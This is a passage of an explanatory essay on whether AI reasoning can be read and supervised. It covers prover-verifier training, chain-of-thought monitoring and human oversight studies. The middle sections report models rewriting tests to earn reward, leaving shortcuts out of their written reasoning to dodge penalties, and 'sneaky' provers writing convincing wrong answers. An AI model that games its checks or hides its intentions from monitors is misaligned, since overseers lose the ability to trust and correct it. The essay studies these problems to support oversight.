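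The larger verifiers were harder to fool. The researchers trained new sneaky provers specifically to attack the verifiers. None found a weakness within 8,000 training steps in verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size that had been through more than the initial round. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fourth round.

The training also produced a model that is good at writing convincing wrong solutions. In later rounds, its mistakes became small and isolated, such as translating a word problem into the wrong equation, and contractors caught fewer of them. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study had design flaws. If the result holds, a developer would have to prevent users from accessing the sneaky role, although it could help train people or programs to spot errors.

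It is also unclear how far the method extends beyond school mathematics. The researchers could train the verifier because they knew the right answers. A company that wants readable advice about a merger or an unusual illness often won't have a right answer to train on.

### Separating the reasoning from the solution

Kirchner and colleagues suggest avoiding the legibility tax by letting the model reason in any form and then having it write a separate solution for people to check. Mathematicians do something similar when they publish a proof without the failed attempts that led to it. For a school problem, or a proof that a computer can check, the reader may only need to know that the solution is right.

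The disadvantage is that the solution no longer has to describe how the model reached its answer. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from explanation. A legible solution lets somebody check the answer, while an explanation describes the model's reasoning, whether or not that reasoning was good. A model that recommends a job applicant because of her surname can still write a sensible case based on her experience. If her experience is excellent, a manager who checked every statement would find nothing wrong.

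Supervisors therefore still have a reason to read the original reasoning, unless the model has learned to leave out the parts they most need to see.

### Why penalties can backfire

If training rewards acceptable reasoning and penalises reasoning that reveals a plan to cheat, the model can avoid the penalty by leaving the plan out of its written reasoning.

Suppose a programming model gets a reward of 1 when its program passes a set of tests. An honest attempt passes 40 per cent of the time, while rewriting the tests always earns the reward. The developer subtracts 0.5 from the reward whenever the model's reasoning mentions rewriting the tests.

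| Behaviour | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut that the reasoning mentions | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut that the reasoning does not mention | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A penalty of 0.7 would reduce the reward for an open shortcut to 0.3, less than the reward for honest work, but a silent shortcut would still get the highest reward. If the model sometimes takes a silent shortcut by chance, training will make it more common. The model doesn't have to intend to deceive, since the algorithm only has to reinforce whichever text gets more reward.

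OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, from 2025, reports that rewarding a model partly on a monitor's judgement of its reasoning could improve both its ability and its behaviour when this training was light. In his essay *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz emphasises OpenAI's other finding, that with enough of this training the models learned to hide their intentions. The forbidden technique is training a model on whatever its developer uses to detect misbehaviour. He thinks developers should never do this, because they would lose the ability to see what the model is doing when they need it most.

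Google later found an example in its own training. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

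For example, if the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, a 26 per cent increase would mean 1,260 in the same number of tasks at the end.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 |

On these assumptions, the number of silent shortcuts roughly quadruples. Someone who only counted suspicious words would think the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by about a quarter. But almost two-thirds of the shortcuts would still appear in the reasoning, so reading it would still be useful.

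In a similar run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. However, one small run doesn't show how large the effect would be in a leading model. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A readable chain of thought is not necessarily a faithful explanation. The reasoning at the end of Google's run could have omitted the shortcut and still been in good English, in which case it would have earned full marks from DeepSeek's language reward.

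### What a model has to write down

Written reasoning is more likely to be faithful when the model cannot solve the problem without it. Arav Dhoot repeated an earlier experiment, giving eleven models hints about the answers to questions. The models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones. When using a hint required real calculation, they had to write it out in their chain of thought.

This is encouraging for long and difficult plans, because a model that needs many steps will probably have to write some of them down. It is less encouraging for simple decisions, such as copying a suggested answer or changing a test to make it pass, which may take so little thought that the model could make them without writing anything about them.

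Developers might be able to encourage faithful reasoning without telling the model which thoughts are acceptable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. The paper measures this with mutual information, which researchers also use to define leakage in concept bottlenecks. Suppose a model answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time. Its reasoning provides 1 bit of information if it always reveals which answer will follow, and 0 bits if it is the same vague paragraph every time.

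Their method doesn't require labels or a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool. They tested it on three models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor by shortening their reasoning, training them against a monitor, or training them on artificial documents. Monitorability improved in all three. The method also made it easier to predict unsafe responses from models that hadn't been altered in these ways.

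These results are promising, but informative writing can still be incomprehensible. If a model wrote "blue" before every "yes" and "green" before every "no", it would provide the full bit of information about its answer without explaining anything. The improvement with monitors suggests that this did not happen in the tests. A developer could also add DeepSeek's language reward, but "blue" and "green" would earn that reward too, so people would still have to read some of the reasoning themselves.

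### Whether to leave the reasoning alone

Google's result supports a simple rule against penalising written reasoning. Developers differ in how closely they follow it. For example, when DeepSeek trained R1 to be helpful, it judged only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, but when it trained R1 to be harmless, it judged the reasoning too. Judging the reasoning could remove harmful text that users might read, but it might also teach the model to keep harmful plans out of its reasoning.

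Developers can also easily break the rule by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an essay from 2026, describes a technical error that exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward in about 8 per cent of training episodes. The same error affected two earlier models, and Anthropic had already found a separate, much smaller error. The essay suggests testing for such errors by changing only the reasoning in a sample of episodes and checking whether the reward changes. It estimates that setting up a fairly reliable process would take a couple of person-weeks.

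Readers of the essay disagreed about how much damage the error had done. One pointed out that the error was limited to tasks such as office work and computer use, where the reward should depend on whether the model completed the task. Another replied that a program judging these tasks might still mark a model down for writing that it planned to cheat. A third quoted Anthropic's results for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, which was exposed to the error much less than its predecessor but showed no significant difference in tests of monitorability.

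Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who contributed to the essay, suspects that Anthropic's models leave more out of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but he doubts that the accidents are the main reason. He thinks the models don't distinguish sharply between their reasoning and their answers. Training that makes an answer look good may therefore also change the reasoning, even if the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning. If he is right, developers cannot fully protect the reasoning just by excluding it from the reward.

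### Words or internal vectors

A model could also do more of its reasoning in its activations, the lists of numbers (vectors) that its calculations pass through, without writing it down. Some people call this "neuralese". It became a public dispute in September 2026, after The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture. draganover (2026) writes in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that Astra is reportedly a looped transformer.

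An ordinary transformer runs through its layers once for each token it writes, while a looped transformer runs through some of them several times. Suppose a model has 60 layers and runs a block of 40 of them three times. Each token then passes through 20 + (3 × 40) = 140 layers, without any additional weights. The model can solve a harder part of the problem before it has to write anything, but people have less of its reasoning to read.

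Words are a slow way for a model to pass information from one step to the next. A token chosen from 100,000 possibilities carries at most about 17 bits, while a list of 5,000 activations of 16 bits each could hold up to 80,000. At Michie's rate of 30 bits per second, a person would need about 44 minutes to read that list, and would still not know what the numbers meant. The engineer in Michie and Johnston's technomorphic objection would see no reason to make the model use words, but Michie and Johnston would have accepted the delay, because they wanted factory robots to talk aloud so that supervisors could listen.

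Hashim quotes Greenblatt's view that the change to Astra, if the report was true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date." Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, was less convinced that looping has anything to do with hiding a chain of thought. His doubt is reasonable, because ordinary transformers also pass activations between layers, and repeating layers is in some ways like adding more of them. A looped model can still write out its reasoning between tokens. A model that fed vectors back to itself instead of writing out its reasoning would be a much bigger change, because supervisors would have no reasoning to read.

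Still, *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) cites safety researchers who said that Astra appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text. Supervisors can try to compensate by translating a model's internal activity into text, but the translation may be wrong.

Keeping the architecture conventional might not be enough to keep the reasoning visible. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, found that models can do more without a chain of thought when their initial training makes them better at predicting text. The usual measure of this is perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the words in a passage. If it gives the next two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the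 model had been choosing each word from four equally likely ones. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and initial training aims to lower it.

Some changes in architecture also helped models reason without writing, as the critics of Astra feared. The study concludes that written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring as developers build more intelligent systems. It acknowledges that its measures are indirect, because a model that can solve a problem without writing may still write out its reasoning. But it suggests that as performance improves, models gradually stop needing to write out their reasoning, and that need is what made the writing informative.

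This is close to Michie's argument that cheaper machines removed the need for compact methods that people could follow. Today's models write out their reasoning partly because they can do only a limited amount in one step. If developers raise that limit, they will have to find another reason for models to write it out.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before release, has observed a similar trend. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

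Competition makes it harder to insist that models reason in words. A company that keeps its model's reasoning visible may lose customers to one that doesn't, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which Pachocki co-wrote, had already recommended that developers consider how their design decisions affect people's ability to read a model's reasoning.

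### Measuring readability at each release

The same paper asked developers to evaluate monitorability and report the results. Constantin writes that under the EU's code of practice, developers report this to the European AI Office. Rudin wanted companies to state what they were giving up with opaque models, and these reports could make them do the same for written reasoning.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* proposes three kinds of test, which concern what influenced a model's behaviour, how it carried out a task and whether its output has a particular property. For example, researchers can add a hint to a question and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the hint changed the answer. In these tests, leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. Monitors that read the reasoning did better than those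 that saw only the model's actions.

The g-mean² score multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90 per cent and clears 80 per cent scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that always raises the alarm catches every real case but scores 0 because it clears no innocent ones.

A separate test measures controllability, a model's ability to change its written reasoning when asked. Low controllability is good for oversight, since a model that struggles to alter its reasoning on request may also struggle to disguise it. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models had surprisingly low controllability and that further training after the initial stage tended to reduce it. By November, OpenAI had found that training by reward and training on text written by other models could each increase it. These results don't necessarily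 conflict, because the effect may depend on the kind of training, but the March result may not hold for later models.

Developers can also miss a problem because nobody has invented a test for it. Vincent Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control over its reasoning, more than any model available in October 2026 had. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the benchmark that measures such control did not exist yet. Developers who report results at release would also have to go back and test older models whenever a new test appeared.

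draganover wants every leading developer to publish the relationship between its models' perplexity and the length of task they can complete without written reasoning, as OpenAI has done. This would give some warning before the reasoning became uninformative, because a developer knows a model's perplexity before the later stages of training begin.

In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of OpenAI's test datasets and code for calculating the score in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. Outsiders can now check a company's scores for models whose reasoning they can see. But publishing the tests makes it easier for a developer to train on them, deliberately or by accident. If regulators set a minimum score, a company could reach it with a model whose written reasoning explains its answers well on the published questions but leaves things out elsewhere. Regulators would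 therefore need to keep some of their questions secret.

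## Whether explanations help people understand and supervise

Michie expected readable programs to make people better supervisors. He assumed that people would understand a program after reading an explanation of it, and that this understanding would help them notice and correct its mistakes. Researchers have since tested both assumptions by giving an explanation to some people but not others and comparing what the two groups can do.

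### Weak, strong and ultra-strong learning

Michie himself proposed a test of the first step. As Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) recount in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, he set out three criteria in 1988 for programs that learn from examples:

- **Weak:** the program predicts better as it gets more data.
- **Strong:** it also states what it has learned in symbols, such as rules.
- **Ultra-strong:** it also teaches people what it has learned, and they then do the task better than people who have only studied the data.

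A neural network that grades X-rays meets only the weak criterion, however accurate it is. ID3 meets the strong criterion even when it prints a tree that a chess master cannot understand. Only the ultra-strong criterion depends on what people can do after studying the program's output. Grandmasters improved after studying AlphaZero's puzzles, but nobody compared them with grandmasters who had studied only the games.

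According to Muggleton and colleagues, nobody had documented an attempt to demonstrate ultra-strong learning in the thirty years since Michie described it. They blame the lack of a practical measure of comprehension.

### A comprehension test for programs

In their own measure of comprehensibility, people study a program briefly and then, without seeing it again, use it to classify new cases chosen at random. The program's score is the mean accuracy of those classifications. The score depends on the readers as well as the program, so the same program might score well with programmers and badly with nurses.

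In the first experiment, 78 students in Osnabrück read four short programs that defined family relationships. Each program called its relationship "p", and the students had to suggest a proper name for it and answer seven questions.

| Relationship | Students who named it correctly | Their average score (of 7) | Average score of those who named it wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
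| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

Students who recognised a familiar concept could use the program better, as Michie would have predicted. But asking them to think of a name before answering the questions did not help, so they may have found the name because they already understood the program.

The results also suggest that length is a poor guide to comprehensibility, so researchers who judge a model's readability by its size could easily misjudge it. The program for "ancestor" was short but hard to follow because it referred to itself, defining an ancestor as a parent or a parent of an ancestor. One version of "great-grandparent" needed eight rules, yet students found that relationship much easier.

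The second experiment tested the ultra-strong criterion on 43 students, using made-up chemistry. The hidden rule had the same structure as "grandparent", but the students did not know this. Of the 22 who had to find the rule from examples, only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on a test. They then read the rules that a program had learned from the same examples, and averaged 5.24 on a similar test. Another 21 students, who read the rules without first trying to find them, averaged 4.33.

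This was the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning, and the improvement was large. However, five of the seven questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing on those alone would earn 2.5 points on average. The students who saw only examples scored less than that, which suggests that some declined to guess. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from greater willingness to answer. The students also already knew Prolog, the programming language the rules were written in.

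### Measuring the effect of an explanation

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, defined the explanatory effect as

E = C(explanation) − C(data),

where C(explanation) is the average score of people who study the machine's explanation and C(data) is the average score of people who study only the data. An explanation is beneficial if E is positive and harmful if it is negative.

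Suppose one group studies a list of leap years from 1901 to 2000 and concludes that they come every four years. On a test of every year from 1901 to 2200, it gets only 2100 and 2200 wrong and scores 298/300, or 99.3 per cent. A second group studies the full Gregorian rule and scores 100 per cent, so the effect of the rule is 100 − 99.3 = 0.7 percentage points. A third group reads a long account of the astronomy, confuses the exceptions and scores 95 per cent, so the account is harmful, with an effect of 95 − 99.3 = −4.3 points.

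The rule's effect is tiny because a random test consists mostly of ordinary cases. If the test covered only 2000, 2100 and 2200, the first group would get one of the three years right and the rule's effect would be 67 points. A supervisor has to catch rare mistakes, so an average over random cases can greatly understate how much an explanation helps her. The average can also hide harm that occurs only in rare cases.

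### Rules that made people worse

Ai and colleagues tested explanations of a winning strategy for noughts and crosses on British undergraduates, German schoolchildren and online workers, and found no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, and the children seemed overwhelmed by the information.

The researchers then disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which players take turns claiming nine territories and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The squares are rearranged, so players are unlikely to notice that it is the same game. A program learned how to win, and the researchers turned the rules it learned into text and pictures. Everybody in the trial practised on nine positions and saw the right moves, but only half saw these explanations.

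The main analysis covered 58 online workers with middling scores at the start, 29 in each group.

| Positions in the test | What the program's rule advises | Result for people who saw explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Complete the set | No better than practice alone |
| Win in two moves | Threaten to complete two sets at once, leaving the opponent no threat | Better than practice alone |
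| Win in three moves | Make one threat, let the opponent block it, then reach a two-move win | Worse than before the training |

Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with a "cognitive window", which resembles Michie's human window. In their theory, a rule does harm if it is too complex for people to learn completely, because they pick up fragments and apply them wrongly. A rule does not help if applying it takes as much mental work as solving the problem without it, as with a win in one move.

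They measure complexity by the number of programs a learner might have to consider. If a program has n clauses, built from m templates and p basic concepts, with at most j conditions in each clause, that number is

mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ.

The Island Game has m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, which allows 4² × 2⁶ = 1,024 possible programs with two clauses, about a million with four and about 34 billion with seven. Ai and colleagues estimated from the players' descriptions of their moves that online workers could manage two clauses and university students four, but the rule for winning in three moves has seven.

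The harm in the trial is a serious warning, but this explanation of it is less certain. The limits of two and four clauses came from the same trial they are supposed to explain, so they need to be tested on new players. A player who is shown the right rule also doesn't have to search through 34 billion alternatives, so the formula may work only because it increases with the length of the rule.

People who played better could not always explain their moves. Online workers who had seen the explanations wrote 37 descriptions of their moves in two-move positions, and only two of those descriptions met the researchers' standard for a good one.

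### Teaching the parts first

If long rules overwhelm people, teaching the rules in pieces might help. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*. Their participants used a balance to put fruit in order of weight. An efficient method is to sort small groups and then merge them, so the researchers taught some participants to merge first and others to sort first. Half of each group also saw explanations of merging based on rules that a program had learned.

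The analysis included 79 of 124 online workers, all with scores close to average on a short reasoning test. People who learned merging first were significantly better at sorting. The explanations had no significant effect on scores for either task.

The cognitive window predicted no benefit for merging, because the program's rule was no easier to carry out than the obvious method. But each of the four groups had only about 20 people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The effect of order supports Shapiro's way of building a large theory from small ones. It also suggests that a supervisor might learn more from a well-planned course on a system than from an explanation of each of its decisions.

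### Explanations written by language models

In the earlier studies, experts wrote the templates that turned rules into text. Language models could do this much more cheaply, and in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would learn from text the models wrote. The researchers taught people to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best test splits the parts that might be faulty into two equal groups. By the formula that ID3 uses to choose its questions, a test that splits eight parts into four and four provides 1 bit of information, while one that splits them into one and seven provides 0.54.

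Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned without explanations, 62 read explanations from language models and 42 read short ones by experts. All then chose tests for circuits, for blocked water pipes and for finding a number in an ordered list. The three groups did not differ significantly on any task.

Three language models had also judged the quality of explanations. They preferred explanations written by language models to the experts' templates that had helped people in earlier studies. They also gave high scores to some explanations that ignored the structure of the circuit, a critical error that the researchers had to catch themselves. A company that relied on such scores could choose explanations that are long and well organised but don't help the people who read them.

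Among the 56 people who did well on their first circuit problem, those with the experts' short explanations did better on circuits than both other groups. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs to be repeated in another trial. The language models were also from early 2025 or before, and current ones may write better explanations. The result still shows why developers should test explanations on people.

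### Applying a rule and judging it

All these trials measured how well people learned to do a task. A supervisor also has to recognise when the program is wrong, which someone could fail to do even while applying its rules perfectly. For example, nurses could easily learn the rule that pneumonia patients with asthma are at low risk and score full marks on a comprehension test, but by following the rule they would send home patients who could die without treatment.

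Kovalerchuk and colleagues make a similar distinction. They call a model "explainable" if an expert understands what it means and how to apply it, and "explained" only if the expert also accepts it based on knowledge from outside the data. For example, knowing how hospitals treat asthma patients gives a doctor a reason to reject the rule.

### Catching a model's mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether readable models help people catch mistakes. In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model multiplied each of an apartment's attributes by a number and added up the results. Some people saw these numbers, while others saw only the predicted price. Some saw a model with two attributes and others saw one with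 eight, but both gave the same predictions for nearly all the apartments. Differences in people's answers therefore came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the numbers in the two-attribute model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its advice no more closely than people who saw the eight-attribute model as a black box. The model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments, so most of the changes they made to its estimates made them worse.

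The most important result concerned an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, or $1.05 million in total, and its prediction was far too high. People who saw the model's workings had the information they needed to spot the problem, yet they corrected the prediction less than people who did not see them. The same thing happened in a second experiment with lower prices.

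Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra information distracted people from the odd layout. In their fourth experiment, they told some participants in a note that the apartment was unusual, and the readable model's disadvantage almost disappeared.

The experiments distinguish understanding a model from correcting its mistakes more clearly than Michie and Johnston's industrial cases do. People could get better at predicting the model's output and still be worse at correcting it. But the participants were online workers who were paid a flat fee of a few dollars to judge homes they would never buy. An estate agent with a reputation to protect might have used the numbers better, as the power engineers did when they found mistakes in New York's grid data.

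An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) reports experiments in which more than 1,500 people worked with AI systems about as accurate as they were. Explanations raised the joint accuracy of the person and the AI when the AI was right but lowered it when the AI was wrong. Suppose the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, and explanations add 2 points of accuracy when it is right but subtract 8 when it is wrong. The net effect is (0.8 × 2) − (0.2 × 8) = 0. In the experiments the net improvement was minimal, and explanations were no better than showing how confident the AI was.

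### Hundreds of experiments on people and AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Explanations made no significant difference. The analysis includes two tasks from one set of experiments that show when a person's involvement helps:

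| Task | People alone (% correct) | AI alone (% correct) | People with AI (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Identifying birds | 81 | 73 | 90 |

People would have done better on the hotel reviews by accepting every answer from the AI, but on the birds they scored 17 points higher than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The rest of the data fit this explanation, with gains where people were better than the AI and losses where they were worse. This is awkward for human oversight, because organisations have the most reason to adopt an AI system when it outperforms their staff.

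In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, such as language models, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. They report differences in standard deviations, so on a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a difference of 0.5 means 5 points. People with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

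This time, explanations were associated with significantly larger gains over people working alone. This is the most favourable result for Michie in this literature, and it covers newer systems than the 2024 analysis. But the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues say the comparison cannot establish a cause.

People can also do better with a model than alone simply by following it. Someone who copied all its answers about the hotel reviews would improve from 55 to 73 per cent without supervising anything. To measure supervision, researchers have to count how often people reject wrong answers and how often they reject right ones, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues partly did when they tested people on unusual apartments.

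### Losing the skill to take over

The people in these experiments were new to the system. Operators in a factory or a cockpit may watch one for years, which could make them better or worse supervisors. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation would tend to make them worse.

Designers automate a process partly because they consider people unreliable, but then leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge pointed out that people lose skills they do not use, so an expert who has spent years watching may be a beginner again when an emergency comes. The emergency is also likely to be harder than normal work, because the machine already handles everything routine. Watching is also difficult, because even motivated people cannot pay close attention for much more than half an hour to a display on which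 almost nothing happens.

She also called monitoring "an impossible task" when a computer makes the decisions because human judgement is not good enough, since the person monitoring it then has no sound basis for overruling the computer. The hotel reviews illustrate this problem.

An explanation might help an operator understand what the machine is doing, but it does not give her practice doing the work herself. Bainbridge recommended having operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift or train on simulators, although simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. The operators at the Hoogovens steel mill, who waited too long to intervene, might have needed this practice as much as better displays.

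The experiments combined in *AutoAnalysis* do not establish how working with AI affects people's skills over time, so Bainbridge's argument is still a reason to doubt that good results in a one-hour trial will last for years.

### Explanations that make checking cheap

Defenders of explanations can reply that many of these experiments used the wrong kind of explanation. An explanation should help a supervisor if checking it takes much less effort than doing the task. If a program classifies 8,633 as not prime, a person who doubts it might have to try dividing by 24 primes, from 2 to 89. If the program also shows that 8,633 = 89 × 97, the person can check the answer with one multiplication. By contrast, a person who knows that a model adds $350,000 for each bathroom still does not know what an apartment is worth.

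Some good evidence supports this reply. The note about the unusual apartment showed people where to look and removed most of the harm that the extra detail had done. Shapiro's printed explanations helped him correct his chess program quickly, because he could check each step on a board. OpenAI's contractors judged mathematical solutions more accurately after training had made the solutions easier to check. In each case, people could quickly compare the machine's work with something they already knew or could see.

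The reply has limits, though. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew which apartments were unusual, while the designer of a real system has to predict which cases it will get wrong. Many decisions also include nothing that can be checked as easily as the multiplication. A manager who reads a careful case for hiring someone can check its facts, but she cannot quickly check whether the person will do the job well.

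A note that an apartment is unusual does not explain the model, so a designer could attach the same note to a black box. Some of the help people need to supervise may therefore not require a readable program.

### What the EU AI Act asks

The EU AI Act writes into law the link that Michie took for granted. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must describe the system's accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, and any features that help explain the output. Article 14 covers human oversight.

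Under the Act as adopted in 2024, both articles were to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

The experiments support some of these duties better than others. A description of when a system tends to fail resembles the note about the unusual apartment, which helped. Information that explains the output has had more mixed results. It helped students with the made-up chemistry, made no difference with the circuits, and made people worse at three-move wins and at correcting the price of the unusual apartment. A developer could satisfy the wording of Article 13 with a table of numbers that makes users less likely to notice a mistake.

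Under Article 14, overseers should remain aware of their tendency to trust a machine too much, but awareness may not be enough. Participants in the apartment study could ignore the model, yet they still gave higher estimates for unusual apartments than people who had no model. The hotel reviews show that overseers may also often be wrong when they override a system that is better at the task than they are.

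When a system identifies someone from a distance, for example by their face, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. This is easier than checks that require knowing how the system works, because people can compare two photographs without that knowledge, although they may still confuse faces that look alike.

Neither article requires developers to measure how many mistakes overseers catch. A developer could measure this by planting errors among a system's normal outputs, then counting how many the overseers correct and how many right answers they wrongly change. Such a test would show whether the people responsible for a system could supervise it and, unlike the certificates that Michie and Johnston proposed, would not require anyone to measure opacity.

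## Overseeing systems that nobody understands

A developer can plant errors in a system's output and count how many the overseers catch without knowing how the system works. The second counterargument to Michie extends this idea to oversight as a whole. People could supervise an opaque system by testing it, keeping a record of its results, proving that it has certain properties, or limiting what it can do. Experts might then keep control of the program without ever understanding it.

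### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended this view with examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. They accept such treatments because patients who get them do better than similar patients who don't. A randomised trial assigns patients to groups by chance, so a large enough difference between the groups is evidence that the treatment works, even if nobody knows how.

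London thinks plausible explanations have often misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. They developed more cancer and died more often than the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

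He concludes that where people know little about causes, they should care more about accuracy than explanation, and he calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". But he would let hospitals use an opaque program only for the specific task on which tests had shown it to be accurate, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. He also wants trials that compare the program with current care, and regular audits afterwards.

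London applies this to the pneumonia patients with asthma. The models correctly predicted these patients' risk under normal hospital care, but it would have been a mistake to use that prediction to decide who could safely go home. Testing the program on that decision would have exposed the problem, but some of the asthma patients sent home might have died in the trial. A doctor could have found the problem by reading one rule. Trials are better evidence than a plausible explanation, but reading the program first can prevent a dangerous trial.

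Some ethicists also defend explanations by arguing that clinicians may refuse to use a program they cannot question, in which case its accuracy helps nobody. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation of a black box can help clinicians make more accurate decisions and justify them. Studies of human supervisors give this only mixed support.

### Scoring hurricane forecasts

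Michie named weather forecasting as a task whose programs people cannot follow. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in its forecasts in 2025 and regularly publishes the accuracy of its forecasts and models.

Many of the Center's older models solve physical equations for the movement of air and heat. Google DeepMind's model instead learned from nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms. In *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry says that forecasters don't know why such models get a forecast right or wrong. The developers don't fully know either. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the model works with data 100 times coarser than traditional models use, and how it can be so accurate at that resolution is an open research question.

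The Center can still measure how well the model works. Every six hours it forecasts each storm's position and wind speed at eight times, from 12 hours to five days ahead. After the season, it compares the forecasts with what the storm did. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, define the skill of a forecast as

skill = 100 × (b − f) / b,

where f is the forecast's error and b is the error of a simple program. The simple program uses the storm's current motion and the habits of past storms, but knows nothing about the current state of the atmosphere. In the Atlantic in 2025, the Center's official forecasts for two days ahead were wrong by an average of 53.4 nautical miles, with a skill of 72 per cent. The simple program's average error must therefore have been about 53.4/0.28 = 191 nautical miles. This comparison makes it harder for forecasters to look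 good just because the season's storms were easy to predict.

The table compares Google DeepMind's model with the official forecasts. The 2026 results come from WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), and the rest from Cangialosi and colleagues.

| Season | Path of the storm | Wind speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, Atlantic | Model slightly better up to three days ahead | About equal at most times; official forecast better at 12 and 96 hours |
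| 2025, eastern Pacific | Model better from two to five days ahead | Official forecast among the best at all times |
| 2026 to 6 September, Atlantic and Pacific | Model better by up to 30 per cent at five days | About equal |

Official five-day forecasts in the Atlantic were off by an average of 162 nautical miles in 2025. Cutting an error of that size by 30 per cent would leave about 113. Google DeepMind tested its model on storms from 2023 and 2024 and found that its three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day ones.

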